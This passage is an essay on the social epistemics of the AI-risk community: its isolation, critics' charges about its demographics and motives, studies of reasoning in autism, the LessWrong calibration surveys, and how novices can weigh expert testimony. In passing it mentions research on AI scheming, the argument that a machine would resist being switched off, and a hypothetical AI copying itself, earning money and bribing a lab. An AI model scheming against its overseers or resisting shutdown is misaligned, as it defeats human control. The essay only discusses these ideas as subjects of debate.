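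Some evidence suggests that the isolation has harmed the research. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers, quoted in Transformer, are concerned about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. They compare these studies with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of them already expected powerful AI soon. But these critics want better experiments because they take scheming seriously.

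Researchers who avoid journals can fairly reply that peer review in computer science works poorly. It is slow and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers now delegate the work to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years in any other field. Machine-learning researchers of every kind therefore post their papers online first. An alignment paper may get no less formal checking than most of these papers, but it may have fewer readers who want to prove it wrong.

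The separation also shows up in co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom among people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics, meaning mostly the harms of present systems. It includes only authors with at least two papers, 4,564 people or 22% of the original set. It finds that they mostly write with others in their own camp and that the links between the camps are fragile. However, people can read and argue with work they would never co-write, and the pattern holds for ethics researchers as well as safety researchers.

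The same goes for the special issue of the journal *First Monday* that published Ahmed's study. Its editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that several of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere, so the authors reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a supportive process. The editors may have been right that ordinary reviewers disliked criticism of powerful people. Alignment researchers give a similar reason for setting up their own forums.

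### Whose idea of a catastrophe

A closed community could also be wrong about what is worth protecting. Two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, made this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that the field's existing methods were not yet adequate and might even increase the danger, for instance because fear of a catastrophe can be used to justify drastic actions.

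In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. They say it defines an existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, not just as human extinction. Calculating this loss requires assuming that value adds up across people and across millions of years, and that a future of technologically enhanced people would be very good. Cremer and Kemp say that most people do not share these values, which is a problem for a field that claims to speak for humanity. They think more people should have a say.

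Some effective altruists reply that democratic methods suit governments better than funders, because a committee that had to reflect public opinion would rarely back a strange idea with a small chance of great success, and would miss causes that the public neglects. This is a good defence of letting funders experiment with their own money, but a weaker one of letting the same small group define what counts as a catastrophe for everyone else.

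The criticism applies much more to the parts of the case for AI risk that depend on values than to the parts about how machines behave. A narrow group may give a narrow answer to the question of whether a world without people could still be a good one. A more varied group might also think of better experiments to test whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, but the correct answer does not depend on who is in the group.

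Arguments from demographics often mix these two kinds of question. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made an early argument of this sort in a 2016 *New York Times* essay about the field's "white guy problem". She suggested affluent white men may see a superintelligent machine as the greatest threat because they do not suffer the harm biased software already does to others. According to TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, made a similar point in *Rolling Stone* in 2023. She said communities concerned with existential risk skew white, male and wealthy, and so tend not to include victims of structural inequality.

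Crawford and Chowdhury make a good case that the AI-risk community's priorities reflect its members' lives, which plausibly explains why some people overlook present harms. A landlord who has never lived in a damp flat, for example, may take no interest in his tenants' mould. But if he says he can smell gas, his ignorance of mould is no reason to stay in the building, and the tenants have at least as much to lose as he does. Similarly, Crawford and Chowdhury would need an argument about AI itself to show that the community's main fear is mistaken.

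In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear of AI to transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group together. Followers of the less familiar movements hope, roughly, to improve human beings with technology, live indefinitely and spread through space. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that almost all of the people who devised this vision of the future were white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Torres finds almost nothing in their writing about what the future should look like from the perspective of, say, Islam, feminism or indigenous communities.

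Gebru and Torres also think these ideas explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. In Torres's account, the founders of DeepMind got the idea from this movement, and Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money and inspired Sam Altman of OpenAI. If so, some of the people warning about the technology helped to start its development. That might make a listener doubt their judgement, or their right to lead the response, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. Torres accepts that many employees of these companies reject the vision or have never heard of it.

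Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the same kind of attack on a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. The reviewer objects that they do not oppose superintelligence for ever, and that Yudkowsky would accept a future in which something better replaced the human species, which the reviewer calls a form of eugenics. Despite this hostility to the community's motives, the reviewer agrees near the end that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but thinks it is nowhere near. The reviewer is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about control, doubts that anyone could ever achieve it, and so wants a permanent ban.

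### Who got a hearing in 2023

In 2023, the complaint about who is in the community became one about who gets listened to. Hinton left Google that year and warned about the dangers of AI, and he received a great deal of press attention. Critics objected that women, several of them women of colour, had been warning about the harms of AI for years and had received far less attention. The obvious example was Gebru, who says Google fired her in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

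*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) lends this case some support. It draws on 75 interviews about AI ethics work with researchers, developers, artists and activists. Work that relied on scholarly authority, automation or numbers had achieved some legitimacy, while work based on people's own experience had not. This would help the AI-risk community, whose members often express their views as percentages. But the interviews concern kinds of evidence as well as kinds of people, and a woman who presents numbers might be taken more seriously than a man who describes his own experience.

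In Fricker's terms, the critics accuse audiences of giving famous male scientists a credibility excess, which means trusting them too much because of who they are. This conflicts with the picture of AI-risk people as eccentrics whom nobody will take seriously, since the same hearer can't trust the same speaker both too much and too little.

Different audiences may misjudge different speakers in opposite ways. A university might give an unknown blogger too little credibility while the Senate gives a Turing Award winner too much, even if both are talking about the same danger. The community was doing rather well in Washington while computer scientists were still treating alignment researchers like missionaries. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums to estimate the probability of doom. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors of the *First Monday* issue,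 said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference in 2023 came from prejudice. Hinton was warning of a different harm from Gebru's, and millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Newspaper editors might also prefer stories about the end of the world to stories about biased software, whoever is speaking. Separating these effects would require comparing responses to the same warning from different speakers. If the critics are right, listeners should defer less to Hinton's fame and give more weight to Gebru's evidence, but they would still have to assess Hinton's reasons.

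### Other small circles, and people outside this one

Defenders point out that other sciences began in small circles. Molecular biology owes a good deal to the friends who gathered around the physicist Max Delbrück in the 1940s to study viruses that infect bacteria. They taught each other's students and spent their summers together, but a sceptic in another city could grow the same viruses and see within days whether the group was right. The comparison therefore helps the AI-risk community more where it has experiments that other people can repeat than where it relies on forecasts.

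Defenders can also say that the community is open to outsiders. Alignment researchers publish much of their work free online, and strangers argue with it at length. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and Saphra says the subject is now "super, super hot" in universities. Newcomers from other disciplines may bring fresh objections, but they will bring fewer if MATS mainly attracts people whom the usual books have already convinced, which is the same problem as with the hundred students.

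The best evidence that the worry about AI is not just one community repeating itself comes from people who reached it by another route. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before Yudkowsky was born, that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more capable. Hinton and Bengio came to the worry from work on neural networks and did not need the community's money or friendship. They may well have read its arguments, so their opinions aren't wholly independent, but they were well placed to spot a technical mistake in them. This doesn't prove them right, but it makes it less likely that a few forum members and funders invented the fear.

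None of these replies addresses the shortage of outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of practice that might. He thinks the norms of mainstream AI research are too weak for work meant to prevent catastrophes, and he borrows stricter ones from fields such as safety engineering. He asks researchers to announce their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. For any major safety claim, they should commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They should also appoint devil's advocates and invite audits from other disciplines. The funding rule would also address one of Ahmed's complaints, because she told Hendrix that she had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links to EA.

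Navaie tested his ideas on ten alignment papers. To the field's credit, nine included a serious discussion of their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. If 30% of alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 3% of the time. Navaie treats the result as a first indication because the sample was small and he coded it alone. A larger study is under way. He also says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research. Without a matching sample of mainstream papers, one cannot say whether alignment researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

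The code is also stricter about claims that a system is safe than about claims that it is dangerous. Navaie wants researchers to treat every safety claim as false until it survives hostile testing, because a mistake could be irreversible. That makes sense for an engineer deciding whether to release a system, but a critic who thinks the community exaggerates the danger would want equally hostile tests of the claim that a system is scheming. Navaie's more general rule, that the strength of any claim should match the evidence for it, would give that critic some grounds for asking for them.

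## The case that unusual minds and outsiders were better placed to see the risk

Some people in the AI-risk community think its distance from universities and respectable opinion let it see the danger. They say universities were bound to neglect an idea that sounded like science fiction, so outsiders who cared unusually little about looking silly took it up instead.

### Working without a licence

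In *Hero Licensing*, a supplement to his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a conversation in 2010 with a critic called Pat Modesto, who has caught him writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky thinks his story has about a 10% chance of being a huge success. Pat puts it at one in a thousand, because Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction before, has consulted none of its leading authors and hasn't read all the original books. Yudkowsky calls this a demand to see his hero licence, meaning proof that he already has enough standing to attempt something important. By 2014 the story had more reviews than any of the 500,000 or so others on its website.

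Another critic, Maude Stevens, asks whether Yudkowsky would really be one of the only people working on the AI problem if it were as important as he says. She supposes that research funders must have looked into it and decided against it. Yudkowsky asks where their analysis is. He thinks they probably never did one, because nobody who awards grants loses a bonus for ignoring an important problem. He accepts that amateurs rarely outguess the stock market, because anyone who spots an underpriced share can make money by buying it, but he thinks hardly anything else works that way.

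That is a good argument, but a conventional economist could have made it. Yudkowsky's explanation of why so few people acted on it is more personal. He thinks most people have an emotion he calls status regulation, which makes them indignant when someone seeks much more status than they already have. Yudkowsky says he lacks this emotion, much as some people lack sexual desire, and he calls people like himself "status-blind", which describes a trait, not a diagnosis. If a patent clerk wanted to rewrite physics, a status-blind person would check his theory without resenting his ambition.

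Yudkowsky does not claim to have thought of AI risk first. He says researchers would happily talk about self-improving machines over coffee, and that the most widely used undergraduate AI textbook discussed the problem. His account suggests that many insiders had seen the danger but hardly any had worked on it.

### Minds that feel at home on LessWrong

Other LessWrong members explicitly make the link with autism. One argues that the site attracts people who are logical, fond of systems and comfortable with abstraction, and that readers who recognise themselves in this description should consider whether they are autistic. In this member's theory, most people are guided by feeling, which leads them to conform to those around them, while autistic people rely on explicit models and evidence. A group of people who conform can all make the same mistake, so it benefits from having a few members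 who don't. The member is about 80% confident of this but gives no figures on who uses the site.

In an older discussion on LessWrong, a member diagnosed with Asperger's, a label that clinicians used for some autistic people, liked the site because it had no small talk and nothing on the page flashed. Another thought people had exaggerated the connection with autism, since someone clever, anxious and obsessive might hate small talk without being autistic. A third expected autistic people to be more likely to think of themselves as rational, but was much less sure that they were.

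### How oddness might help

A group of computer scientists in 2005 might hear the argument that a capable machine would have a reason to stop people switching it off, and find no flaw in it. Most would see that nobody else was alarmed and go back to work, and their own calm would reassure the others. Someone who misses social cues or doesn't care what colleagues think might keep thinking about the argument. If he decided it was right and said so in public, he would need to be able to tolerate ridicule, possibly for years.

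If experts kept quiet about AI risk to avoid embarrassment, that would explain why the first people to work on it were unusual. It would also weaken one argument against those people, that experts knew about the idea for decades and did nothing, because the experts' silence would not be much evidence that they had found a mistake. But people who keep thinking about a strange argument after everyone else has stopped will do so even when the argument is bad.

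Ridicule may scare off timid people, but it can also drive its targets together, whether or not they are right. In *Book Review*, a 2019 post about Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson fondly calls them "sneered-at nerds" who follow ideas wherever they lead. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but regarded AI risk as a distraction from climate change. He gives four reasons for later drawing closer to the community. One is that strangers attacked him online over a personal comment about his youth, and he found out who his friends were. He says himself that this was no evidence of how likely a dangerous AI was. The rapid progress of machine learning was evidence, and so perhaps were the research papers he began to find interesting.

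### Reasoning in autism

If people with unusual minds are better at telling good strange arguments from bad ones, psychologists should be able to detect it. *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder* (Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli, 2021) reviews experiments in which autistic people made fewer common reasoning mistakes. People tend to prefer keeping $30 out of $50 to losing $20 of it, although the outcome is the same. This framing effect was much smaller in autistic participants. They were also less likely to let money they could not get back influence their plans. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten coins, and neither gets any if the other player refuses. Autistic players were twice as likely as others to accept a stingy offer, which is rational if a player cares only about getting coins.

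Another experiment, by Farmer and colleagues, tested whether a useless extra option changes people's choices. In an example from *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, someone who prefers salmon to steak should not switch to steak because frogs' legs are added to the menu. Shoppers do change their minds in this way, but autistic adults in the experiment did so less. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults with Autism Make More Consistent Choices*, the researchers registered the design and analysis of their autism study in advance and published their data, so they had little room to pick a flattering result.

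Work on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, better shows what the advantage might be. Participants read about Jerry, who sits at a desk, makes telephone calls and owns stocks. Many then said that Jerry was more likely to be a broker and a plumber than to be a plumber, which is impossible, because every broker who is also a plumber is a plumber. Autistic participants made this mistake less often. But when the description fitted neither job, as with a plumber who is also a zookeeper, they overrated the combination much as other people did. They apparently understood probability no better than anyone else, but were less likely to be misled by a description that fitted.

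That resistance could count against the warnings about AI as easily as for them. A story in which a machine copies itself across the internet, earns a fortune and bribes a laboratory is also a conjunction of events, so people who are less swayed by how well a story fits should find it less convincing than others do.

A study of how people respond to bad news is more helpful to the defenders. The researchers asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them the true rates, and then asked again. Most people revise their estimates more when the news is good, but autistic participants revised theirs equally for good and bad news. Someone who responds this way might well take a new danger seriously sooner. However, the researchers could give participants the true rates, which nobody can yet do for AI catastrophes.

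Evidence about reasoning in general is more mixed. Suppose a coffee and a pastry cost $1.10 together, and the coffee costs a dollar more than the pastry. The pastry costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Rozenkrantz and colleagues report that autistic people, and others with strong autistic traits, get such puzzles right more often. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* likewise describes two studies in which both groups relied less on intuition and more on deliberation.

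Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, used seven updated puzzles because the old ones had appeared in newspapers and online. They compared 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults of similar age, gender and cognitive ability. The autistic adults rated themselves as less intuitive, but they found no meaningful difference in how well the two groups reasoned. This fits the LessWrong member's guess that autistic people are more likely to think of themselves as rational than to be rational. It is also a reason to be careful with people's descriptions of their own minds, even when they are sincere.

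On its own, a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. Bastan and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.73 standard deviations, which would mean the average autistic person did better than about 77% of the other group. If the true gap were half as large, they would have missed it roughly two times in three. Some earlier studies were no bigger, and they cite one study of 26 autistic people and 22 others as a guide to their own sample size.

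Larger studies cast doubt on the general advantage. Bastan and colleagues cite a paper based on four of them, in which no link between autism and measured reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability. Some of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from comparing cleverer volunteers with less clever ones. *The Development of Intuitive and Analytic Thinking in Autism* mentions that differences in understanding metaphors can also shrink or disappear when the groups have equal ability.

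Experiments on caution in autistic people have had conflicting results. In the beads task, participants see beads drawn from one of two jars with different mixtures of colours and must say which jar the beads came from. In one study, autistic adolescents asked for more beads than other adolescents before deciding. In another, autistic adults asked for fewer beads than other adults of similar ability, and in half the trials they decided after a single bead.

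There is better evidence for a narrower advantage. When people learn which options bring rewards, they tend to give credit to irrelevant things, such as where the winning option happened to be. Ben-Artzi and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration to test two rival theories, one predicting that autistic people would do this more and the other that they would do it less. Participants who reported an autism diagnosis did it substantially less, and so did people with more autistic traits.

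That last result matters for the AI-risk community because it can apply to people who are not autistic. In 2012, the 367 LessWrong users who reported an AQ score averaged 24.1, above the public's average but well below the usual cut-off. Some of them may therefore be better than most people at ignoring irrelevant cues. But the experimenter in a laboratory knows which cues are irrelevant, while people arguing about AI often disagree about that.

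### How sure, and how often right

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things he calls 70% likely happen. Rationalists practise calibration, and the organisers of LessWrong's 2012 survey tested it by asking people when Thomas Bayes, the clergyman whose theorem rationalists admire, was born (1701), and how sure they were that their answer was within 20 years.

*2012 Survey Results* (2012) calls the outcome "atrocious". On average, respondents gave themselves about a 34% chance of being right, but only about 16% were. Of the 118 people who were about 50% sure, 17% were right, and of those who were 75% to 85% sure, 36% were right. The survey's author hoped that casual visitors were to blame, but the roughly 210 people who had belonged to the site for at least two years and earned some credit there did no better.

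A group could do this badly on one question and still be well calibrated in general. If you ask a hundred people whether Rome or New York is further north, most will confidently and wrongly say New York, because its winters are colder, even if they are well calibrated about other pairs of cities. Their answers are closer to one test of calibration than to a hundred, because everyone is relying on the same misleading clue. The survey's author suspected a similar clue, since Bayesian statistics feels modern, and the median guess was indeed 1780. The previous year's calibration results had been "pretty good". Even in 2012, confidence was some guide to accuracy, since 86% of the people who were at least 95% sure were right.

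The result shows that practice had not taught rationalists to allow for a trick question and that many of them could share an error without noticing, though it does not show that they are worse calibrated than other people. Forecasts about superintelligence could go wrong in the same way if they all rest on the same guess.

Yudkowsky has also tested his own calibration. For each of ten questions, he gave a range that he was 90% sure contained the answer, and he missed one, as a well-calibrated person should expect. But someone whose ranges contained the answer only 80% of the time would do at least as well in nearly two tests out of five, so ten questions are too few to distinguish that person from a well-calibrated one.

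### Cranks and pioneers

Social cues carry information. When an experienced engineer winces at a design for a perpetual motion machine, he may be protecting his profession's dignity, but he has probably also seen several such machines fail. An inventor who doesn't notice the wince, or who attributes it to snobbery, misses an easy warning that his design may not work. He may also be tireless, independent, indifferent to ridicule and sure that he has followed the argument to its conclusion.

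Yudkowsky has his character Pat object that crackpots in physics also feel they have good reasons they can't get across. Yudkowsky answers that Pat's disbelief is no evidence, because Pat would disbelieve anyone without recognised standing, whether or not their project was going to succeed. Pat replies that nobody who buys a lottery ticket can give a good reason to expect to win, including the eventual winner. Both have a point. Pat's disbelief cannot help anyone identify the outsiders who will succeed, but someone who predicts failure for each outsider will seldom be wrong.

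Yudkowsky knows that his advice could encourage cranks. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that a sloppy thinker will always find some reason to distrust the experts, even physicists talking about the Higgs boson. He recommends an economics textbook for amateurs who think that economists are idiots about inflation. In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he tells readers to test their skills whenever they can get an answer within a minute or a week. This is sensible, but few predictions about superintelligence can be tested that quickly.

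As another check, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters, recommends balancing the details of a case against the record of similar cases. In a review of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a blogger points out that Yudkowsky tends to treat these two approaches as opposed, whereas Tetlock wants forecasters to use them together. Tetlock's best forecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique. For AI, that might mean looking at earlier technological scares and at earlier technologies whose makers dismissed the danger.

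Rationalists can use argument as a substitute for social cues. Aaronson says they enjoy it when a visitor challenges them. That helps with objections that people can put into words and care enough to make, but it helps less when an expert has only a vague feeling that something is wrong and leaves without mentioning it.

### Being right once

Defenders can still point out that the community warned about AI early. AI has advanced faster than many critics expected, but the predicted catastrophe has not happened, so it is not yet certain that the community was right. Even if the warnings prove correct, one success would be weak evidence that unusual minds are good at spotting dangers.

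Suppose 200 small groups of unusual people each champion a different alarming idea that experts ignore. If being unusual doesn't help, each group might have a 1% chance of being right, and the chance that at least one is right is 87%. If being unusual doubles each group's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one is right is 98%. We would expect at least one group to be right either way, so finding one should barely change our minds about whether being unusual helps. If we had picked a single group in advance and it had turned out to be right, that would be better evidence, but it would still only double the odds that being unusual helps.

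The story of the fan fiction has the same weakness. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew that the fan fiction had succeeded, and he admits that hindsight might have distorted his memory of the odds. His everyday practice of giving odds before he knows the result is better. He once gave odds of 3 to 1 that some puzzling notes on his refrigerator were about a computer game, and they were. He also gave 5 to 1 against two characters in a television drama sleeping together, and they did. He learns only a little from each result, so he aims to collect many of them.

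A fair test of whether unusual minds are better at seeing risks would also have to count many of their beliefs, including those that proved wrong. In the 2012 survey, people's estimates of catastrophic risk were correlated with their estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), aliens and the idea that everyone lives in a simulation. If the same openness lies behind all of these beliefs, the test should include all of them, not just AI risk. Openness also had not led most respondents to put AI first. Asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose AI and 23% chose an engineered pandemic.

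## The case for judging arguments on their merits, and when the speaker still matters

Some people think that claims about projection, closed circles and unusual minds are irrelevant to whether the case for AI risk is sound. They hold that the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and that the courage of the people who first made this one can't make up for any flaw in it. On this view, readers should judge the argument without considering who wrote it.

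Judging arguments on their merits is a good approach for anyone who can do it. But much of the case for AI risk reaches people as testimony, and listeners who have to take someone's word for a claim also have to consider who is making it.

### Reading the argument and forgetting the author

A reader can test the argument about instrumental goals without knowing who wrote it, by looking for a goal that gives a machine no reason to keep itself running. Later learning that the author was a lonely teenager terrified of death would not make any step of the argument better or worse.

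Rejecting the argument because of the teenager would be the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a common form of it, which is to assume that someone is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to make the mistake. Suppose your neighbour tells you that the tree between your gardens is about to fall, and you know he has hated it for years because it shades his tomatoes. His dislike of the tree may well explain the warning if someone checks the roots and finds them sound, but if you start with his motive, you may never have the roots checked. A critic makes the same mistake by explaining the fear of AI by male ambition or a lost religion without first showing that the danger isn't there.

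Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect objections to AI risk and file the ones about the speakers under "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias". One such objection is that many leading safety researchers don't write code. They reply that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand that a biological weapon could start a pandemic. Another is that MIRI only pretends to be saving the world, in order to make money. They think it would be odd for someone who was after the public's money to pick an obscure and unintuitive subject and then study it for years. (That was a better reply before large grants became available.)

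They also discuss the charge that Elon Musk talks about AI risk to boost his sales or win the race to build AI. They answer that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before a critic made the charge. This may clear Musk, but it isn't evidence about AI, because even a good defence tends to be about motives once a critic has raised them.

Sceptics' views can also be explained away by their motives. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier paper under the same main title, points out that many AI researchers' careers, funding and share options depend on nobody obstructing AI development. He compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also cites a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, that some people may reject the idea of superintelligence because a machine that outperforms them would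 threaten their self-worth. Learning that someone worries about AI out of anxiety, or dismisses the risk because of share options, doesn't tell a listener whether AI is dangerous.

Yampolskiy himself does not judge arguments only on their merits. He complains that people listen to psychologists, web developers (a reference to Cegłowski) and "professional atheists" on AI safety, and thinks that their lack of formal training should count heavily against their opinions. Yudkowsky wrote *Hero Licensing* largely to protest against demands of this kind. In the introduction to their later survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise to reveal the critics' motivations, but they then say that they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. In their section on ad hominem attacks, they quote a writer who dismisses the computer scientist Peter Bentley, a sceptic about superintelligence,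 as "simply offended".

### When the cause of a belief should weaken it

The philosophers Roger White and Katia Vavova have both written about when learning the cause of a belief should make a person less confident in it. Having a cause can't be enough, because every belief has one. A geographer may believe that the Earth is round because a teacher told her so when she was six, but being reminded of this gives her no reason to abandon the belief.

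Other causes do matter. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks you to imagine sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. He would have called out "red Ford" whatever was going past, so his words are no evidence of what passed.

The important question is therefore how likely the person would have been to hold the belief if it were false. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes.

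Suppose that 90% of one type of person would believe AI was dangerous if it was, and 80% would believe it even if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so a listener who learns that one such person believes in the danger should multiply her odds by 1.125. If she started by giving the danger a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, her odds should become 1.125 to 9, or about 11%. If 90% of another type would believe in the danger if it was real, but only 30% would if it wasn't, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Her odds should then become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

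A complete debunking explanation would make the ratio exactly 1, so the listener should stay at 10%. But if she reached 10% partly by trusting people like this, she should go back to what she thought before she trusted them.

On the same invented figures, a calm member of an anxious group is very informative. Among people of the type that nearly always worries, 10% would be calm if the danger was real and 20% if it wasn't. Hearing from one calm person therefore lowers the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 5%, whereas hearing from one worried person raised it by only one percentage point. A critic who thinks that people in the AI-risk community would worry whatever the facts should therefore pay particular attention to its calm members.

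Nobody knows the real figures. A critic who attributes the fear of AI to temperament is implying that the second percentage is close to the first, and could support this by counting the false alarms that the same people have believed.

An alignment researcher may realise that he first took AI risk seriously because his friends did. He can go back through the argument alone, but if the friendships also affect how he judges it, he may repeat the same mistake. This is a difficulty for the view that arguments should be judged only on their merits, because the judgement of whoever assesses them may be flawed.

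A climber at high altitude has reason to doubt his arithmetic because he knows that thin air impairs it. An AI-risk researcher would need comparable evidence that his friendships or temperament distort his reasoning about AI before doubting his conclusions in the same way. The mere possibility gives him little reason to change his mind, because it applies equally to the critic who raised it.

### What a listener can go by

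Goldman says that if a stranger in the street tells you a theorem you can't check, it matters a great deal whether she is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. His paper is about a harder case, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and the listener, whom he calls a novice, knows too little to decide between them. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

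A novice who cannot check experts' arguments can still use them to judge the experts. Many of an expert's statements, such as the claim that a certain training method can leave a system with a hidden goal, are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

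MIRI answered nearly every point in the exchanges with Cegłowski and Chollet, and Alexander answered Chiang. A novice who compared how many objections each side had answered might well favour the community. But people whose job is to answer objections usually reply last, and a web developer with a business to run has less reason to continue the exchange.

Tallying which objections have been answered can also mislead. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe how the deeper arguments might reach only people whom the first arguments had already persuaded. If 1,000 people start reading a three-step argument, and at each step half of those remaining leave because of some objection, only 125 finish. The other 875 never see the replies to their objections, and the people who do see the replies never found those objections convincing. Each objection therefore looks thoroughly answered, even though most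 readers left because of one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think this could explain why weak sceptical arguments survive in public, and it would explain equally well why believers feel so sure.

Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report sponsored by a company is therefore surprising, and a doctor should probably pay attention to it.

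An AI company's employee who says the technology could kill people provides more evidence than one who says it is safe, because the warning goes against the employer's apparent interest. The warning might still be advertising, since it implies that the product is very powerful. Safety researchers have the opposite interest because their grants depend on there being a danger, so it would be more informative if they said things were fine. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, had no obvious reason to want them to be dangerous.

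Finding a bias on one side of a debate does little to settle it if the other side has the same bias. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to roughly the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman worries more about a bias that an entire field shares, because a novice then learns little from asking a second member of the field. A field might leave out people with certain points of view and so miss evidence they would have noticed, or its members might exaggerate their findings to outsiders to attract funding. Critics make both complaints about the AI-risk community, but both apply at least as naturally to companies selling AI.

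Goldman thinks that a person's track record may be the best evidence of all. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. An expert who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that other people don't.

Nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction in this way, but a novice can look at what people said about the progress of AI, and the worriers have done better on that than Pinker. Vague predictions are little help. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever cleverer machines, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The passage he quotes gives no date or probability, so it is hard to judge how well the panel did.

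Goldman also points out that a doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have done so by guessing. Someone who predicted in 2010 that AI would advance quickly was choosing from far fewer options, and so could more easily have been right by luck. Being right about AI's progress also doesn't necessarily make someone right about its dangers. A person who correctly predicted in 1900 that cars would become fast might not have known how many people they would kill.

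### Who the experts are

Goldman regards credentials as a kind of agreement between experts. A university gives degrees to students who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that existing degree holders think important. A degree is therefore useful to a novice only if those degree holders know what they are talking about. On AI risk, people disagree about which degree an expert should have.

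Some would ask for a background in computer science. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, on the question of what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards. He remarked that most people who asked it were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. Others say that only the opinions of the engineers who build and test the systems count.

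Yampolskiy replies that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. He considers most AI researchers the wrong experts and would turn instead to specialists in AI safety. He and Ambartsoumean accuse computer scientists of epistemic trespassing, or judging questions outside their own field. They suggest that safety experts should assess AI researchers' claims about safety.

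This would be fair if everyone agreed that the safety experts were experts. But people mostly go into the field because they already think AI is dangerous, so the people judging a sceptic's doubts would already have rejected them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledge in a footnote that a subject such as astrology can have experts even though people dispute its validity.

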